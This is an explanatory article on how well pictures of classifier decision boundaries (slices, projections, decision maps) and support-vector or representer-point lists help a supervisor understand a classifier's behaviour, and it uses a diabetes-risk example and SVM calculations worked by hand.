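# How reliable is visual inspection of a classifier's decision boundaries?

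## What a decision boundary is and what understanding one requires

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. It might label a patient's test results "high risk" or "low risk", an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph as one of the ten digits. Engineers usually fit the function to training data, which are examples that already have labels, instead of writing it by hand. They then apply it to unlabelled inputs. The fitted function assigns a label to every possible input, including the vast majority that no one will ever check. The decision boundary is the surface across which the label changes. People who build or oversee classifiers often draw all or part of this boundary, or an approximation of it, and study the drawing to learn how the classifier behaves.

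### A risk classifier with two features

A feature is one measured property of an input. Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients by their risk of diabetes and measures two features: blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Every patient is then a point on a sheet of graph paper, with BMI along the bottom and glucose up the side. A simple classifier for this job first computes a number, the score. With weights invented for illustration:

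score = 0.04 × glucose + 0.10 × BMI − 8

Logistic regression, a standard method for producing classifiers of this form, converts the score into a probability of high risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, so the classifier labels patients with positive scores "high risk" and the rest "low risk". A patient with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 32 has a score of 1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.77 and the label "high risk".

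The decision boundary is the straight line where the score is zero, which is glucose = 200 − 2.5 × BMI. It passes through a glucose level of 120 at a BMI of 32 and through 100 at a BMI of 40. For each extra point of BMI, the label changes at a glucose level 2.5 lower. Anyone with the drawing can read off the label of any patient within the range of the axes.

A decision zone is the set of inputs that a classifier gives the same label. Here, the high-risk zone is everything above the line. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, call these zones decision regions. The formal definitions of the boundary match the picture on the graph paper. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea (2019), in *Image-Based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries*, define it as the set of points where the classification function changes value. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines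 it as the union of the edges of the zones.

Other kinds of classifier produce zones of other shapes on the same sheet. A decision tree applies a sequence of thresholds to one feature at a time, so its zones have horizontal and vertical edges, like a staircase. A neural network can produce curves, and one of its zones may consist of two or more pieces that do not touch, as Princeton University's *Decision Boundaries* points out. *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) gives a small example, a network with two input features and eight hidden units. Colouring every pixel by the label of the corresponding input gives one large orange zone and a blue zone in two separate pieces. In the clinic, such a second piece might be a pocket of "low risk" among patients with very high glucose, which a doctor would want to know about.

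Researchers who study neural networks often use the score to define the boundary differently, as the set of inputs whose labels are equally probable. The two definitions give the same line for the clinic's classifier only because its threshold is one half. If the clinic chose to flag everyone with a probability above 20%, the line where the label changes would drop by about 35 milligrams per decilitre, but the line of equal probability would not move. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) reports that a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs gave almost every training image a probability close to one, so no training image was near a tie. The boundary of a well-fitted classifier can therefore run through regions of input space that contain no examples, where there is the least evidence about the right label.

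### Why the drawing stops being complete

Suppose the clinic now adds age, in years, with a weight of 0.03, and changes the constant from −8 to −9.5. For patients aged 50, the boundary is the same line as before. For patients aged 30 it is 15 milligrams higher, and for patients aged 70 it is 15 milligrams lower. A patient with a BMI of 32 and a glucose level of 115 is "low risk" at 50 and "high risk" at 70. The old drawing still shows the exact boundary for 50-year-olds, but it gives the wrong label for this patient at 70.

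With three features, the full boundary is a plane in three-dimensional space. In general, a boundary in a space of n features has n − 1 dimensions. Bishop and Bishop give this rule for linear classifiers, and the same reasoning applies to most curved boundaries. "Score equals threshold" is one equation in n unknowns, so once you fix the values of n − 1 features, the equation restricts the last one to particular values. A score that stays at the threshold over a whole area would be an exception. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an experiment on how people read explanations of classifiers, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression on a real diabetes dataset with seven features, so its boundary has six dimensions. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 features and a boundary of 783 dimensions.

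Evaluating the classifier everywhere on a fine grid avoids the geometry, but it is practical only with few features. With 100 steps per feature, two features need 100 × 100 = 10,000 evaluations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Seven features need 100^7, or 10^14, which takes a little over three years at a million evaluations per second. Even with only two values per pixel, black or white, an MNIST image has about 10^236 possible versions, so coarser steps do not make the grid practical for images. The lecture slides *Machine Learning 1* illustrate the same exponential growth by counting the cells of a regular grid in one, two and three dimensions.

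Computing time is one obstacle to seeing a decision boundary, and the number of dimensions is another. For some classifiers, only the second matters. Eight numbers (seven weights and a constant) exactly describe the boundary of a linear classifier on seven features, so finding it does not require a grid, but it still has too many dimensions to draw on paper. *DeepView* (2019), which introduces a method for visualizing deep networks, makes the general point that the decision function is itself high-dimensional, and that an unguided projection of it to two dimensions would lose information drastically.

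Drawing a classifier with many features in two dimensions requires choosing what to leave out. A slice holds all but two features fixed. To make a decision map, software turns each pixel into a full input by an approximate rule and colours it with the classifier's label. A third option is to train a simpler classifier on two features and draw that one. Wang reproduces an example of this from the software library scikit-learn, in which four support vector machines (classifiers whose boundary depends on a subset of the training points) are trained on two of the four features in a dataset of iris flowers. The drawings show these classifiers completely, but a classifier trained on all four features would be a different function with a different boundary.

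### Agreement, coverage and interpretation

Whether such a picture is reliable breaks down into three questions, and a good answer to one of them guarantees nothing about the others.

Agreement is whether the picture matches the classifier in the places that it depicts. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) reports a case where agreement was poor. A network trained to recognise digits in colour photographs labelled 95.3% of them correctly. But on a decision map made by a standard method, only 25.3% of the photographs fell on a pixel whose colour matched the network's label, a share known as map accuracy. The map was broken into small scattered zones, which made the classifier look bad. When the photographs were instead arranged by how much each of their pixels contributed to the network's output, map accuracy rose to 85.4% for the same network.

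Coverage is how much of the relevant input space the picture shows. A slice through the seven-feature diabetes classifier can agree with it perfectly, because the classifier is run at every pixel, but the slice contains only 10^4 of the 10^14 points on the grid described above, or one in ten billion. That fraction exaggerates the problem, since most points on the grid are combinations of test results that no patient has. The relevant inputs are those the classifier will receive in use, and estimating how many of them a picture covers requires knowledge of the patients as well as the classifier. Largely for this reason, Wang treats the quality of decision maps and their coverage as separate research questions.

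Interpretation is what the viewer concludes from a picture, and that conclusion can be false even when the picture is faithful to the model. Making the picture more faithful does not necessarily fix this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model accurately from whether that accuracy produces understanding in a person. Researchers have studied the first at length but have largely left the second untested. In the paper's experiment, people saw a curve with a highlighted stretch and had to predict which of two labels a simulated AI would give it. When the highlighting was entirely correct, they scored 69% on average, against 50% for guessing. That figure does not transfer to decision boundaries, which are a different kind of picture, but there is presumably still a gap between seeing a correct picture of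 a boundary and forming a correct belief about it.

### What a supervisor needs to know

A supervisor here is anyone who must judge whether a classifier behaves acceptably, whether or not they built it. "Understanding" is too vague a word for what a supervisor needs, and we can test it only by breaking it down into things the supervisor can do.

The least demanding kind of understanding is reading the picture correctly. A supervisor shown the line for 50-year-olds should be able to say that a 50-year-old with a BMI of 30 is labelled "high risk" once glucose passes 125. Xuan and colleagues tested this with statements that participants could judge from the picture alone, about, for example, whether raising one person's glucose to a given level, with everything else unchanged, would change the prediction.

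Forward prediction requires more of the supervisor, who has to predict the classifier's output on inputs that he or she has not seen it label. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the term counterfactual simulation for a closely related task, in which the person changes one feature of an input to obtain a different label. This comes close to finding where the boundary lies relative to one particular patient.

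Forward prediction is easy to test badly. Xuan and colleagues' logistic regression is right about 81% of the time, so someone who knew every patient's true condition but nothing about the classifier could predict its output about 81% of the time by always giving the true answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) prevents this by balancing the test items between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, so that someone who knows only the true answers does no better than chance. It also criticises earlier studies for testing people on the same items they had learned from, and it requires a prediction for every input, so that a method gets no credit for explaining only a few convenient cases.

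Even a fair test of forward prediction can miss a misunderstanding of the classifier's rule. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the simulated AI's labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Such a person might predict well until the inputs change so that the real rule and the imagined one give different labels.

A supervisor also has to know where the classifier errs, and a drawing of the boundary shows only what the classifier does. If the clinic applied the same classifier to a population in which diabetes sets in at a lower BMI, the line on the graph paper would not change, but the classifier would miss more patients. Only labelled data or medical knowledge can reveal this. A picture by Rodrigues and colleagues of a network trained on MNIST shows the same difficulty. It has a sizeable island of the label "3" near a single training image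 of a "3" that lies far from the other 3s and closest to a group of 8s. To tell whether the island is a mistake, one has to see what digits in that neighbourhood actually look like.

Finally, the supervisor must know what the picture leaves out. Xuan and colleagues tested this by pairing a slice through glucose and BMI with the statement that these two are the most influential of all seven factors for the person's result. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the slice contains no information about the other five. The statement is easy to accept because the only two features shown naturally look like the two that matter. Decision maps have a comparable limit. According to Wang, they show where the boundaries lie but cannot directly link particular properties of the inputs to how those boundaries form.

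### Why look at all

The usual alternative to a picture is accuracy, a single number that leaves out a great deal. Rodrigues and colleagues trained three classifiers on a set of outdoor images with 19 features and seven classes. The accuracies were 89%, 87% and 95%. Plots of the data points, coloured by label, looked much alike for all three and left blank gaps where the viewer had to guess at the boundary. Maps with every pixel filled in were easier to tell apart. In the most accurate classifier, the zone of one label stretched into areas where the other two classifiers assigned different labels, and each classifier had its own small islands of one label inside the zone of another. All three maps used the same arrangement of points, so the arrangement cannot account for these differences. People readily notice such shapes, gaps and islands, and these suggest which inputs to examine next.

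A poor map also produces islands. When Rodrigues and colleagues kept the same MNIST network but changed the method that arranges the points on the plane, the network's zones broke into fragments with complicated borders. Watkin and colleagues saw similar fragmentation in the map that agreed with their network on only a quarter of the photographs. A supervisor who sees an island cannot tell by eye whether the classifier or the map produced it. One check is to compare the island's colour with the classifier's labels for real inputs that land there, but this is impossible if none do.

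## What support vectors reveal about a classifier

A support vector machine (SVM) can be inspected without a picture. It labels a new input by comparing it with certain training points, called support vectors. The boundary depends only on these points, so removing the rest of the training data would not change any label. If the clinic's seven-feature classifier were an SVM, the doctors could see what the boundary is based on by reading the records of the patients who are support vectors, without having to draw a six-dimensional surface. How much they would learn depends on which patients those are.

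### The widest gap between two classes

If one straight line can separate two classes of points, infinitely many can. An SVM uses the line that stays farthest from the nearest points on either side. Its score has the same form as the clinic's:

f(x) = w · x + b

where w holds the weights, w · x is the weighted sum of the features, and b is the constant. The sign of the score again gives the label, positive or negative. The distance from an input to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling w and b together doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was, so the scale is a free choice. The usual choice gives the nearest points scores of +1 and −1. The empty band between those two scores is the margin, which is 2 / ‖w‖ wide, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. If y_i is the label of training point x_i, either +1 or −1, the training problem is

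minimise ½‖w‖², subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Poulet's *Cooperation between automatic algorithms, interactive algorithms and visualization tools* describes the same solution geometrically. If the smallest convex outline is drawn around each class, the boundary crosses the shortest segment between the two outlines at its midpoint and at a right angle.

Software often solves an equivalent problem, the dual, in which every training point has a weight α_i of zero or more. The weights minimise

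½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i α_i, subject to Σ_i α_i y_i = 0,

and the score becomes

f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b.

K is the kernel, a function that compares two inputs. For a straight boundary, it is the dot product x_i · x, so the sum equals w · x, where w = Σ α_i y_i x_i. Every point beyond the edge of the margin has a weight α_i of zero and drops out of the sum. The support vectors are the points with α_i above zero.

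### An example by hand

Take two positive points, (1, 1) and (2, 3), and two negative points, (−1, −1) and (−3, −2). The inner points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the closest pair across the classes, so suppose that only they have non-zero weights. The condition Σ α_i y_i = 0 makes the two weights equal. The dot product of each inner point with itself is 2, and with the other it is −2, so the quantity to minimise comes to 4α² − 2α. It is smallest at α = 0.25, which gives

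w = 0.25 × (1, 1) − 0.25 × (−1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5).

The score at (1, 1) has to be 1, so b = 0 and the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0. The outer points have scores of 2.5 and −2.5, beyond the required ±1, which confirms that they need no weight. The margin is 2.83 wide, the same as the distance between the two inner points.

Deleting (2, 3) doesn't change the boundary, because that point's weight was already zero. Moving the training point (1, 1) by 1.5 units, to (1, −0.5), turns the boundary by about 31 degrees. The closest pair is now (1, −0.5) and (−1, −1). The segment between them has direction (4, 1) and midpoint (0, −0.75), so the new boundary is 4x1 + x2 + 0.75 = 0. As a result, an input at (1, −2) changes from negative to positive, and one at (−1, 2) changes from positive to negative.

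### Overlapping classes and curved boundaries

Real classes usually overlap, so SVMs in practice allow exceptions at a price. Each training point gets a slack ξ_i, the amount by which it falls short of the required score, and the training problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

The user sets the penalty C for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A high C penalizes these points more heavily, while a low C allows more of them in exchange for a wider margin. In the dual, the only change is a cap on the weights, 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C, and every such point has a weight equal to the cap.

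In the four-point example, any C of 0.25 or more leaves the solution unchanged. With C = 0.05, the inner points' weights reach the cap of 0.05, the outer points get weights of 0.02, and w shrinks to (0.2, 0.2). All four points are now support vectors, but the boundary is still the line x1 + x2 = 0.

To get a curved boundary, the user replaces the dot product with another kernel. The polynomial kernel is (x · z + 1)^d, where the user chooses the degree d. The Gaussian, or radial basis function, kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²). It is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and γ sets how quickly it falls. Either kernel produces a boundary that is straight in a space with more features, but the software never has to compute those features. The formula for f(x) is otherwise unchanged, but the boundary in the original features can bend, and a decision zone can consist of several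 pieces.

### Reading the list of support vectors

The list of support vectors is mainly useful to a supervisor because it shows which cases the boundary depends on. In the clinic, each support vector is a patient whose diagnosis and measurements someone can check, and an error in either may move the boundary. An error in the record of a patient far from the boundary usually does no harm, unless it puts the patient inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

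Inspection can start with the patients whose weight equals C. The classifier gets these patients wrong or only narrowly right, perhaps because of a wrong label or a faulty measurement. Khatami and Schultz (2019), in *Open-Box Training of Kernel Support Vector Machines*, use α_i, averaged over several training runs, as one of three signs that a training point may be an outlier. In their test on wine ratings, one wine had an exceptionally high value, and the user halved its influence on training. They also warn against trusting such scores blindly. A mislabelled wine and a correctly labelled but unusual wine can have the same weight, and suppressing the unusual wine removes evidence where the classifier has little other evidence.

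According to Khatami and Schultz, a very high share of support vectors indicates that the SVM has memorised its training data instead of learning a general pattern. This can happen with a Gaussian kernel when γ is so large that every training point has almost no similarity to any other. No point can then get its required score from its neighbours, so every point becomes a support vector. The resulting classifier can label all its training data correctly without having learned anything about the space between the points. But the four-point example with C = 0.05 also had a share of 100%, and its boundary was the simplest one possible. Interpreting a high share therefore requires knowing C, γ and the SVM's accuracy on data it did not train on.

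Support vectors are poor examples of their classes. They lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary, while typical members of a class usually lie elsewhere. A doctor who looked only at the support vectors would see borderline patients and apparent misdiagnoses, and might conclude that high-risk patients generally have glucose levels close to the threshold.

With a non-linear kernel, the list of support vectors does not even show the shape of the boundary. Take one positive point at (0, 0) and negative points at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With a polynomial kernel of degree 2 and no slack, all three are support vectors, with weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The score is 1 − x1²/2, so the positive zone is an endless vertical strip between x1 = −1.41 and x1 = 1.41. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives the same support vectors and the same ratio of weights, but the positive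 zone is a small oval that extends about 0.94 to each side of the origin and 1.17 above and below it. The polynomial classifier labels an input at (0, 5) positive, while the Gaussian one labels it negative. Someone who knew the kernel and its settings could calculate the shape, but few people could see it by looking at the points, and nobody could with hundreds of support vectors.

### Three interactive tools

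Ma, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *EasySVM*, go further and argue that a set of support vectors gives no insight to users who want to know the reasons for a classification. Several researchers have tried to provide that insight with pictures. Poulet drew the separating plane as a line on a scatter plot of every pair of features, which he thought easier to understand than support vectors. On a diabetes dataset the SVM labelled 77.8% of the cases correctly, but the lines in the plots did not necessarily separate the two classes. The method also works only for linear kernels.

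In *Visualization of Support Vector Machines with Unsupervised Learning* (2006), Hamel placed support vectors on a self-organising map, a grid of cells that each hold a full set of feature values. Training takes one data point at a time, finds the cell with the most similar values, and shifts that cell and its neighbours towards the point. After training, neighbouring cells hold similar values, and each data point belongs to the cell that matches it best. Hamel marked the support vectors and drew the boundary between the classes by hand.

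The map of a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features had a benign side and a malignant side, with most of the support vectors along the border. Hamel inferred from the smooth border that a few features would be enough, and a map based on fewer features looked much the same. A map of 52 cervical smears had a corner where every sample was a support vector, and Hamel suggested looking for a biological reason why those samples were hard to classify.

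The method worked less well on a leukaemia dataset, which had 7,129 measurements of gene activity for only 38 patients. Some support vectors landed very far from the drawn boundary, where a viewer would naturally take them for secure cases. When Hamel retrained the SVM on the five highest-ranked measurements, it had fewer support vectors, and most of them were close to the boundary. The SVM had separated the full dataset perfectly, but this was weak evidence of a real pattern, because a plane can almost always separate 38 points in thousands of dimensions, even if the labels are random.

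Hamel supported the method with these case studies alone. They don't measure how often the map agrees with the SVM, and they involve no users. The algorithm that arranges the points receives no information about the classifier, so some agreement between the two is informative. But people tend to draw smooth lines through the gaps between two classes, so the smoothness Hamel interprets may come partly from the drawing.

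EasySVM, a tool by Ma and colleagues, lets the user take part in training. It projects the data into two dimensions, showing support vectors as rectangles and other points as circles. The user can turn the projection until the separating plane appears edge-on as a line, with each point's distance from the line proportional to its true distance from the plane. The user can correct or delete training points, change C, and replace one linear SVM with several that each cover part of the data.

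Ma and colleagues tried this on data from a robot that follows walls using 24 ultrasound sensors. The task was to choose between moving forward and turning sharply right. A single linear SVM reached about 80% accuracy on the training data whatever the value of C. Rotating the projection showed that the data had two branches, and separate SVMs for the branches reached about 91% and 94%. On test data, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. In this one dataset, looking at the data led to a better classifier, but the comparison was only with a linear SVM. An ordinary SVM with a Gaussian kernel might have found the curved boundary automatically. Ma and colleagues did not test whether users understood the classifier better.

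Khatami and Schultz chose tougher comparisons. Their tool shows the training points in a projection based on the SVM's own kernel, so points the SVM treats as similar tend to appear close together. A heat map shows how accuracy, the share of support vectors and other measures vary with C and γ. Users can reduce the influence of individual features and training points, and they did so with three small datasets. The table gives F1 scores on test data. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the classifier flags.

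| Training method | Wine quality | Sex from brain scans | Liver disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Automatic, features chosen by F score | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Automatic, features chosen by mutual information | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| With the tool, user 1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| With the tool, user 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The tool helped with the wines, which had only 50 training examples, and with the brain scans, which had 59 training examples and 110 features. It did not help with liver disease, where the training set was larger and had few irrelevant features. The only two users were Khatami and Schultz, who say that testing it on experts in the method favours the tool and call for proper studies with people from other fields. The test set for the brain scans had only 86 people, so the gain there amounts to a handful of cases.

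Higher accuracy would not have shown that the users understood the boundary. On the brain scans, user 1 chose C = 32 and γ = 0.5, while user 2 chose C = 8,192 and γ of about 0.0001, with a different set of features. Their F1 scores differed by 0.01. Neither user had to predict how the classifier would label a new person. Khatami and Schultz expect that a better understanding of the data and the classifier will often be a stronger reason to use such tools than better accuracy, but they measured only accuracy.

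### Support vectors for deep networks

Most image and text classifiers are now deep networks, which do not come with a list of weighted training points, but there is some reason to think that an equivalent list exists. Late in training, the examples that the network labels least confidently account for most of the change in its parameters, and those it already labels confidently have almost no effect. *Deep Support Vectors* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that training a linear model on separable data with a standard loss leads towards the SVM solution. Later work extended this result to feedforward networks, but under strong assumptions, such as training on the whole dataset at every step and using no altered copies of the images.

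Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid most of these assumptions by looking only at the final layer. In many networks, the last step multiplies a list of learned features, f_t for a test input t, by a matrix of weights to produce one score per label. Suppose that training adds a penalty λ times the squared size of that matrix to the average loss, and that it continues until the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient to zero and rearranging gives the matrix as a weighted sum of the training examples' features. The scores for the test input are then

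Σ_i α_i (f_i · f_t), with α_i = −(1 / 2λn) × (gradient of the loss on example i with respect to its scores),

where n is the number of training examples. This is the SVM's formula with the dot product of the final-layer features as the kernel. With the usual loss for classification, the weight of an example for its own label is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives that label. An image labelled correctly with probability 0.99 has a weight proportional to 0.01, and one that gets only 0.3 has a weight proportional to 0.7. As in an SVM, the borderline and misclassified examples count most. Unlike in an SVM, hardly any weight is exactly zero, so the supervisor gets a ranking of the whole training set and has to decide where to stop reading.

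Yeh and colleagues used the method to find a plausible cause for a real mistake. Their network, trained on animal photographs, misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. In all 12 cases, the same four training images were among the strongest evidence against "antelope". Each showed antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and had the other animal's label. They concluded that training on such images had led the network to suppress "antelope", and suggested removing the images or allowing several labels per image. They did not report retraining the network without those images, which would have tested the explanation.

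In a second experiment they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs and had a simulated user check the images in order of weight. Checking by weight recovered as many wrong labels as influence functions, an older method that estimates how the loss on a test input would change if a training example counted for more or less. It also gave higher accuracy after the corrections, and both methods beat a random order. The experiment shows that the ranking puts useful images near the top, but because the simulated user always fixed the label correctly, it doesn't show whether a person would recognise the problem.

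Representer points, Yeh and colleagues' term for the examples with the largest contributions, also explain less about the network than support vectors do about an SVM. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language classifiers, notes that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model. An SVM's kernel is a short formula that the user chose, while the kernel here is everything the network does before its last layer. When the method matches a test image to a training image, the supervisor still has to guess in what respect the two are similar.

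Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a bolder claim about the whole network. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss on the training examples. Every step also changes the output for any other input x. The contribution of training example x_i to that change is a product of two factors. One is how much the loss on x_i would fall if its own output changed. The other is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients of the outputs for x and x_i with respect to the parameters, which is large if the same parameter changes would move both outputs in the same direction. Adding up the contributions over the whole of training gives

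f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.

K is the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel summed along the path of training. The term a_i is an average of the first factor, and b is the output of the untrained network. Domingos concludes that the parameters of a deep network are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that this makes them much easier to interpret.

The equation is correct in the limit of infinitely small steps, but it resembles an SVM less closely than it appears to. Domingos notes that a_i and b depend on x. The network therefore has different weights for every input, and no single list of examples fixes its boundary as the support vectors do in an SVM. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer an earlier line of the proof, where the weights do not depend on x but the sum has to run over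 every moment of training. Domingos also shows that moving the loss factor into the kernel makes every a_i equal −1, so the weights alone cannot identify important examples the way α_i does.

Courtois and colleagues also prove a version for steps of finite size. The bound on its error grows with the sum of the squared step sizes, so raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the bound 10,000 times larger for the same number of steps. Both values lie within the range they call typical. In experiments on simple tasks, the kernel helped them understand a network's predictions, but they found limits on what it could explain when they trained a network to judge whether shapes were connected.

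Lee and colleagues look for a small set of images that plays the role of support vectors. They define these images by conditions modelled on the equations that an SVM's solution satisfies. The network must label each image correctly, each image must have a weight of zero or more, and the weighted loss gradients of all the images must add up to the network's parameters. The images must also look natural, which the method encourages by penalising noise and requiring the conditions to hold after changes such as cropping. The method can select such images from the training data or synthesise new ones from noise.

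The conditions leave out complementary slackness, the equation that puts an SVM's support vectors at the margin or inside it. Lee and colleagues argue that their images satisfy it anyway, because the network's confidence in them falls during synthesis. This fall suggests that the images are moving towards the boundary but does not measure how close they get. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence with support vectors is intuitive and not rigorous.

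Retraining gives a more direct comparison. An SVM retrained on its support vectors alone, with the same settings, has exactly the same boundary. Lee and colleagues synthesised 50 images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and trained a new network on them, which labelled 39% of the test images correctly. When the synthesis started from real training images, the figure was 54%, better than the three rival methods they compared under the same restriction. Guessing would give 10%, so the images contain information about the classes. But a network trained on all 50,000 photographs does far better than both of these networks, so the synthesised images do not determine the boundary as an SVM's support vectors do.

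Support vectors may still show a supervisor something about a classifier. The synthesised deer had antlers, and the synthesised cats had pointed ears. When Lee and colleagues erased the antlers from a photograph of a deer and made its ears pointed, the network labelled it a cat. When they smoothed a cat's ears and added antlers, the network labelled it a deer. They infer that the network relies on antlers and would do worse in winter, when deer have shed them. A supervisor would want this warning and would not have got it from accuracy on the original test set. But each edit changed the ears as well as the antlers, so the edits do not show how much the antlers matter on their own. Testing the network on photographs of deer in winter would show this.

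## Slices and linear projections of a boundary with many features

A list of support vectors shows which cases a boundary depends on, but not its shape. To see the shape, a supervisor needs a drawing, such as a slice or a linear projection. A slice holds all but two features fixed. A linear projection keeps all the data points and flattens them onto a plane whose axes are weighted sums of the features. The simplest projection plots two features and ignores the rest.

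A slice shows the decision boundary exactly, but only within one plane. A linear projection includes every data point, but inputs that differ only in the hidden features appear at the same position.

### One classifier drawn both ways

Take a classifier with three features that labels an input positive when

x1 + x2·x3 > 0.

On the slice at x3 = 1, the boundary is the line x1 = −x2, and raising x2 pushes an input towards the positive label. On the slice at x3 = −1, the boundary is x1 = x2, and raising x2 pushes an input towards the negative label. At x3 = 0 the boundary is x1 = 0, and x2 has no effect. All three drawings are exact, but a viewer who reads one correctly and assumes x2 has the same effect elsewhere will be wrong about the other two.

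Now suppose that x3 is always either 1 or −1, and that we project the data onto x1 and x2. Two inputs can land on the point (0.2, 1). The one with x3 = 1 has a score of 1.2 and is positive, while the one with x3 = −1 has a score of −0.8 and is negative. This happens wherever |x2| exceeds |x1|, because there the sign of x2·x3 decides the label. If x1 and x2 both range from −1 to 1, this region is half the area of the plot. The classifier labels every input without ambiguity, but hiding x3 mixes positive and negative points together in this region, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier is unsure about them.

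A different projection removes the overlap. If the vertical axis is x2 + 3·x3, the inputs with x3 = 1 land between 2 and 4, and those with x3 = −1 land between −4 and −2, so one slice appears above the other. This works only because x3 has just two values. If x3 could be anything from −1 to 1, the boundary would be a saddle-shaped surface, and every flat projection would have some overlap. Projecting three features onto a plane hides one direction. The labels stay unmixed only if the boundary runs parallel to that direction everywhere, and a saddle has no such direction.

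A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the edge-on view separates the labels completely, however many features there are. Users of EasySVM also look for this view.

### Turning the view until the boundary is a line

Caragea, Cook and Honavar looked for this edge-on view in *Gaining insights into support vector machine pattern classifiers using projection-based tour methods* (2001), which examined linear SVMs on data with eight features. A tour is a moving sequence of projections. In a manual tour, the user changes how much one feature contributes to the view, and the points move. The classifier stays the same, and each point's position is still an exact weighted sum of its features.

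Cook, Caragea and Honavar (2004) describe the method in full in *Visualization in Classification Problems*, using 572 Italian olive oils described by their levels of eight fatty acids. One of their SVMs separated Sardinian oils from northern ones. To show its boundary, they filled the data space with a grid of points, kept those very close to the boundary, and plotted them with the oils. They then added acids to the view one at a time until the grid points collapsed into a line.

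Because oleic acid had a small weight, they had thought it contributed to the boundary mainly through its correlation with linoleic acid. The tour showed that they were wrong. A combination of linoleic and arachidic acid separated the two groups cleanly, but the SVM separated them in a different direction, which also involved stearic acid. In the final view, the boundary was too close to the northern oils. This should not happen with an SVM without slack, so they rechecked their calculations several times, but the boundary did not move.

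Visual inspection alone can miss a separation between classes. A linear SVM perfectly separated oils from three northern areas, although Cook and colleagues might have concluded from the plots that the areas could not be separated. Using the SVM's weights as a guide, they found a view, combining most of the acids, in which the three groups were distinct.

All this evidence comes from one dataset, with the method's inventors as its users. For a linear SVM, software can also compute the edge-on view directly from the weights, without a search. The tour's advantage is that the user sees what each feature adds on the way to that view. *Visual Methods for Examining SVM Classifiers* (Caragea, Cook and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to finding outliers and choosing the SVM's settings. According to Khatami and Schultz, it also illustrated how the boundary varies when the SVM trains on random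 subsets of the data. A supervisor should know how much the boundary varies, because there is little point in studying its exact position if it moves whenever a few training examples are left out.

Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022) combine projections with slices in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, because curved boundaries generally have no edge-on view. The user can drag a feature's axis to turn the view, move the slice or change its thickness. Their example uses four body measurements of penguins from three species. They ran two classifiers on a dense grid of points in all four dimensions: a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and linear discriminant analysis, which draws straight boundaries.

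In one projection the real penguins formed three distinct clusters, but the classifiers' decision zones overlapped. Laa and colleagues then kept only the grid points close to a plane through the centre of the data. Some overlap remained, because a slice with any thickness still flattens the points inside it. Adding bill depth to the view removed most of the overlap and revealed the difference between the classifiers. The random forest's boundary between Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins ran close to the Chinstraps, where it might misclassify new birds, while the other classifier's boundary was better placed. As with the olive oils, the projection that separated the data well did not show the boundary clearly.

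### Adding distance to a flat plot

Another approach is to let the projection mix the labels and add back some of the lost information. Migut, Worring and Veenman (2015), in *Visualizing multi-dimensional decision boundaries in 2D*, use linked scatterplots that also show each data point's distance from the boundary. They draw the boundary with Voronoi cells. A data point's cell is the part of the plot closer to it than to any other data point, and the drawn boundary runs between cells whose points have different labels.

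In the three-feature example, the two inputs at (0.2, 1) would still coincide, but the viewer could see from the distances that neither is a borderline case, and so that the overlap comes from the projection. The drawn line is much less informative. It runs halfway between neighbouring data points, regardless of where the classifier's label actually changes, and it would break the overlapping half of the plot into a patchwork.

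Users of this method can also set the classifier's threshold by choosing a point on a performance curve, and immediately see the effect on the plots. This would be useful in the clinic, where a lower threshold catches more high-risk patients but also flags more healthy ones. Migut and colleagues support their case with demonstrations on public datasets, including ones on liver disorders, diabetes and breast cancer.

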